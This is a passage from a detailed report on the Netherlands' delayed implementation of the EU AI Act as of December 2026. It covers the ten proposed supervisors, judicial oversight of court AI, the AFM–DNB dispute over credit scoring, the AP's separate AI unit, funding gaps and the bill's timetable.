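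The fall of the cabinet does not explain the delay before it. A week after Szabó's departure, and less than two months before a deadline the Netherlands later missed, the ministries were still designing the system of supervision. To meet the deadline, a bill would already have had to be well on its way through parliament. Szabó shared responsibility for this with Beljaarts and Struycken, although Beljaarts, as coordinating minister, had the main responsibility for getting the law ready.

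## The 2026 draft law and what it leaves unsettled

The Netherlands, like several other member states, missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for designating its supervisors. On 29 September the government promised to inform parliament once it had decided how to organise supervision. That took until 20 April 2026, when Aerdts, state secretary for economic affairs and climate, sent the lower house a letter and opened a six-week public consultation on a draft implementation act.

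In the letter, published by the Tweede Kamer, Aerdts wrote that the cabinet had chosen to design the system carefully and accepted that the law would probably take effect later than the AI Act prescribes. Companies and public bodies had to comply in the meantime.

The draft, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, mainly sets out who the supervisors are and what powers they have. According to Conventus Law, the government did not add national requirements in the few places where the AI Act allows them.

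### Ten supervisors

The cabinet proposed ten market surveillance authorities. The five existing product regulators (NVWA, ILT, RDI, the labour inspectorate and the health inspectorate) and the two financial regulators (AFM and DNB) follow from the AI Act's defaults, which the cabinet saw no reason to depart from. It added the AP for most of the remaining work, and two judicial supervisors for AI in the courts. Accounts that list eight authorities have probably left out the two judicial ones.

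Aerdts wrote that the cabinet had largely adopted the advice of the AP and the RDI. Aleid Wolfsen, the AP's chair, said it had adopted the advice almost entirely, according to Security Management's *EU AI Act Nederlandse toezichthouders AP en RDI krijgen sleutelrol*. The cabinet did follow the advice on the choice of supervisors, with one large exception.

| Subject | Advice of November 2024 | Proposal of April 2026 | Outcome |
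|---|---|---|---|
| Annex I products | Five existing product regulators | The same five | Kept |
| Critical infrastructure | RDI and ILT | RDI and ILT | Kept |
| Biometrics, education, employment, public benefits and services, emergency calls | AP | AP | Kept |
| Law enforcement, migration, democratic processes | AP | AP | Kept |
| Courts | AP | Procurator general at the Supreme Court; president of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division | Changed |
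| Credit scoring, pricing of life and health insurance | AFM and DNB for financial services; AP elsewhere | The same | Kept |
| Prohibited practices | AP; AFM for manipulation and exploitation by financial institutions | The same in the letter; the draft act also names DNB | Mostly kept |
| Transparency duties | AP; AFM and DNB for financial institutions | The same in the letter; the draft act names only AP and AFM | Mostly kept |
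| AI literacy (staff's knowledge of the AI they use) | No allocation | AP, AFM and DNB | Added |
| Single point of contact | No allocation | RDI | Added |
| Coordination | AP and RDI | AP and RDI | Kept |
| Information sharing | A broad legal basis for all supervisors involved | A basis for authorities with a role under the Act; for others, only if a minister lists them | Partly adopted |

The draft requires the designated authorities to conclude a cooperation protocol and lets them exchange the information they need. The education inspectorate, a sectoral supervisor, is not one of the designated authorities. If the AP found a fault in school software, the draft would let it share the details with the inspectorate only after a ministerial regulation had listed both bodies. This would still give the inspectorate more than it has now, but the regulators had also wanted the law to provide for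 agreements with sectoral supervisors on priorities and interventions.

### AI in the courts

The regulators had recommended the AP for the courts without working out how an outside authority could inspect a judge's AI system. The cabinet avoided the problem by choosing supervisors from within the judicial system. The procurator general would supervise high-risk AI in the district courts, the courts of appeal, the Supreme Court and two specialised tribunals, and the president of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division would do the same for that division.

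The two judicial supervisors would have far weaker powers than the other eight. Under the draft, a market surveillance authority can generally impose fines up to the AI Act's maximum, obtain an AI system under a false identity and, with an investigating judge's permission, enter a home without the resident's consent. The judicial supervisors would have none of these powers.

The Council for the Judiciary (Raad voor de rechtspraak), which represents the courts' interests in legislation, had no weighty objections to the bill. But it asked in its *Advies conceptwetsvoorstel uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026) how supervision without the normal enforcement powers could meet the AI Act's requirement for effective and dissuasive penalties. It also wanted a clearer boundary between the roles of the procurator general and the AP. On a literal reading of the bill, the procurator general would supervise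 only high-risk systems, leaving the AP to enforce the prohibitions and transparency duties inside the courts.

The council gave the example of software that assigns cases to judges according to their specialisation, workload or leave. Draft guidelines from the European Commission do not treat such software as high-risk, yet it could affect how courts do their judicial work. The council therefore wanted the procurator general to supervise any AI that can influence that work, whatever its risk category. This would protect judicial independence more consistently but would also extend the weaker form of enforcement to more systems.

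### Who would check a credit score

Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a consumer loan. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is an Annex III use, so the system would have to meet the high-risk requirements, including those on testing for bias. DNB would check compliance, because it licenses banks. A smaller lender licensed by the AFM would answer to the AFM, even if it used the same model. An energy supplier that used the model to decide which new customers must pay a deposit would answer to the AP.

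The bank would still have other supervisors. If its chatbot failed to tell customers they were talking to a machine, or manipulated them into borrowing, the AFM could act. The AP would continue to supervise the bank's use of personal data under the GDPR.

The draft act names the AFM, DNB and the AP together as supervisors for credit scoring and leaves a ministerial regulation to assign categories of companies to each. Until that regulation exists, it is unclear who would supervise a software company that sold the same model to a bank, a lender and an energy supplier.

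The AFM objected to the division of supervision between itself and DNB. In Dutch financial supervision, the AFM looks at how companies treat their customers, and DNB looks at whether they are financially sound. In its *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), a test of whether it could carry out the law, the AFM argued that the AI Act protects individuals and so matches its mandate. It wanted both regulators to supervise the prohibitions and the high-risk requirements, each from its own perspective.

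The argument is strongest for a case like the bank's. A customer who loses a loan because of a biased model has suffered the kind of harm the AFM exists to prevent, but the draft assigns supervision of the model to DNB. However, the AFM's solution would have two authorities supervising compliance with the same requirements at the same bank. Even under the draft, the AFM considered close cooperation essential because the two could otherwise disagree on whether a system is high-risk.

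The AFM also pointed out gaps that would affect enforcement. The draft contains no rules on publishing warnings, measures and penalties, so the AFM could not publicise them as it does under financial law. It wanted that power, along with the stricter secrecy rules of financial law and permission to use information from AI investigations in its other work. It still judged the law workable if the government met its conditions.

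### A separate AI supervisor inside the AP

The energy supplier would deal with two parts of the same regulator. Aerdts proposed that the AP supervise the AI Act independently of its data protection work, with neither task subordinate to the other.

The draft act would require the AP to make one board member, other than the chair, responsible for its tasks under the implementation act. The board could take decisions on those tasks only if this member voted for them, which would give the member a veto but no power to decide alone. Decisions under the GDPR would not need the member's vote.

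The AP would also have to separate its AI Act staff from its other staff, although both groups could share support services. In the energy supplier's case, one group might examine whether the company had a lawful reason to process its customers' data, and the other whether the scoring model met the requirements for high-risk AI. The company could pass the first test but fail the second. Separation would make the AP less likely to treat AI supervision as an extension of privacy law, but the AP would have to keep the two groups from both asking the company for the same information.

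The draft would also let the minister of economic affairs issue policy rules for this part of the AP, after consulting the justice minister. The rules could cover how the AP cooperates with other supervisors and runs its share of the AI sandbox, a scheme in which regulators advise developers on complying with the Act. They could not cover high-risk AI in policing, migration, the courts or democratic processes.

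The draft does not name the algorithm directorate but would, in a sense, raise its status. The regulators had justified the AP's large role partly by the expertise the directorate was building, and the draft would write the AP's coordinating task for the AI Act into law. The AP would decide whether the directorate becomes its AI Act department. The directorate also works on simpler algorithms that fall outside the Act, and the draft does not settle where that work would go.

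There is no evidence that the 2025 evaluation of the AP, which Struycken had asked members to wait for, led to the separation. Aerdts did not mention the evaluation in the letter and named the regulators' advice as the starting point. The AP itself had wanted to keep the new task recognisable.

### A contact point without a casting vote

The RDI would be the single point of contact, although the draft formally gives this role to the minister of economic affairs, whose ministry includes the RDI. The draft likewise names ministers rather than inspectorates as the supervisors of critical infrastructure. A parent with a question about an AI system at school could contact the RDI, but the AP would have the power to investigate the system.

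The Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026) collects the written questions that five parties sent about the plan in June 2026, but contains no government answers. Most of the parties worried about fragmentation. The VVD thought Aerdts had explained how the cabinet wanted to spread the supervision but not why. The Christian Democrats asked how people would know which authority to approach, and the right-wing party JA21 asked which authority would take the lead when powers overlapped.

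Aerdts had defended the design in April, arguing that companies would keep supervisors they already knew and that giving the rest to the AP would prevent further fragmentation. This is a reasonable defence of having ten supervisors. A single supervisor would have meant overriding the AI Act's defaults for products and finance, and it would have given a lift manufacturer or a bank a new regulator without removing the old one.

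The draft law does not answer JA21's question. It would require the cooperation protocol to include agreements on interpreting the AI Act's terms as uniformly as possible. But it gives neither the AP nor the RDI a casting vote, and its chapter on cooperation has no rule for deciding which authority prevails in a dispute. The authorities could agree on a procedure in their protocol, as the regulators suggested in 2024, but the law would not oblige them to.

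### Funding the new work

Aerdts did not promise the supervisors extra money. The letter allowed for more funding but also for shifting priorities within existing budgets, and the intended authorities first had to work out what their new tasks would cost. PRO, a left-wing party, thought it unrealistic to expect the authorities to do the work without considerably higher costs. D66, a liberal party, asked whether the cabinet agreed that existing supervision should not suffer.

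The AFM licenses about 6,600 financial companies. It would also supervise compliance with some of the Act's rules by about 340 banks, insurers and pension funds licensed by DNB. Its cost plan for 2025 to 2028 includes four full-time posts for this work. After a few trial investigations, the AFM concluded that four would not be enough. It expected to find the extra staff within its existing plan, but could not yet estimate the cost of the IT systems, including one for reporting serious incidents.

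The government's budget gives the AP €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026, according to *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026). The total does not show whether it includes money for the AI Act. Either way, the cut makes it harder for the AP to prepare for what would be the largest role in the new system. The draft law would let supervisors charge companies for some enforcement costs, but the AP would need specialists before it could begin an investigation.

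A lack of funding could also delay the law. Aerdts wrote that the cabinet could submit the bill to parliament only once it had found full funding. PRO asked whether this meant the supervisors would get all the extra money they needed.

### The position in December 2026

The consultation and the compulsory tests by regulators and advisory bodies were the first stage. The Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering, the part of the economic affairs ministry handling the bill, planned to prepare it for the council of ministers around the summer of 2026. The Council of State would then advise on it, and the cabinet would revise it before sending it to the lower house.

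In early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Council of State's advice had appeared or that the bill had reached parliament. On 17 November, as part of the debate on the economic affairs ministry's 2027 budget, El Boujdaini and Kathmann (2026) were still calling, in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s*, for an inventory of what supervision of the AI Act requires.

The Act's prohibitions and AI literacy duty have applied since February 2025. According to Monterie (2026), in *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen*, the transparency duties followed on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission also began enforcing the Act. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models do not fill the gap in national supervision. A Dutch web shop that passes off its chatbot as a human employee breaks the Act, but the AP cannot fine it for that until the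 implementation act is in force.

The EU has given the Netherlands more time for high-risk systems. The Europese Commissie's *Voorstel voor een verordening van het Europees Parlement en de Raad* (2025), known as the AI omnibus, proposed amendments meant to simplify the Act and led to the postponement of the Annex III requirements to December 2027. The whole Act will apply by 2028 at the latest, according to the Raad voor de rechtspraak. A Dutch law passed in the first half of 2027 would therefore still be in time for the requirements on AI in schools and recruitment, but more than two years late for the prohibitions.

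The omnibus may also change what the Dutch authorities have to supervise. Under the amendments that the Raad voor de rechtspraak described in July, the European AI Office would in some circumstances become the only supervisor of an AI system whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, except for high-risk systems in the courts. Aerdts had said that the cabinet would adapt the bill to the omnibus where necessary, so the AP's share of chatbot supervision could shrink before the AP starts that work.
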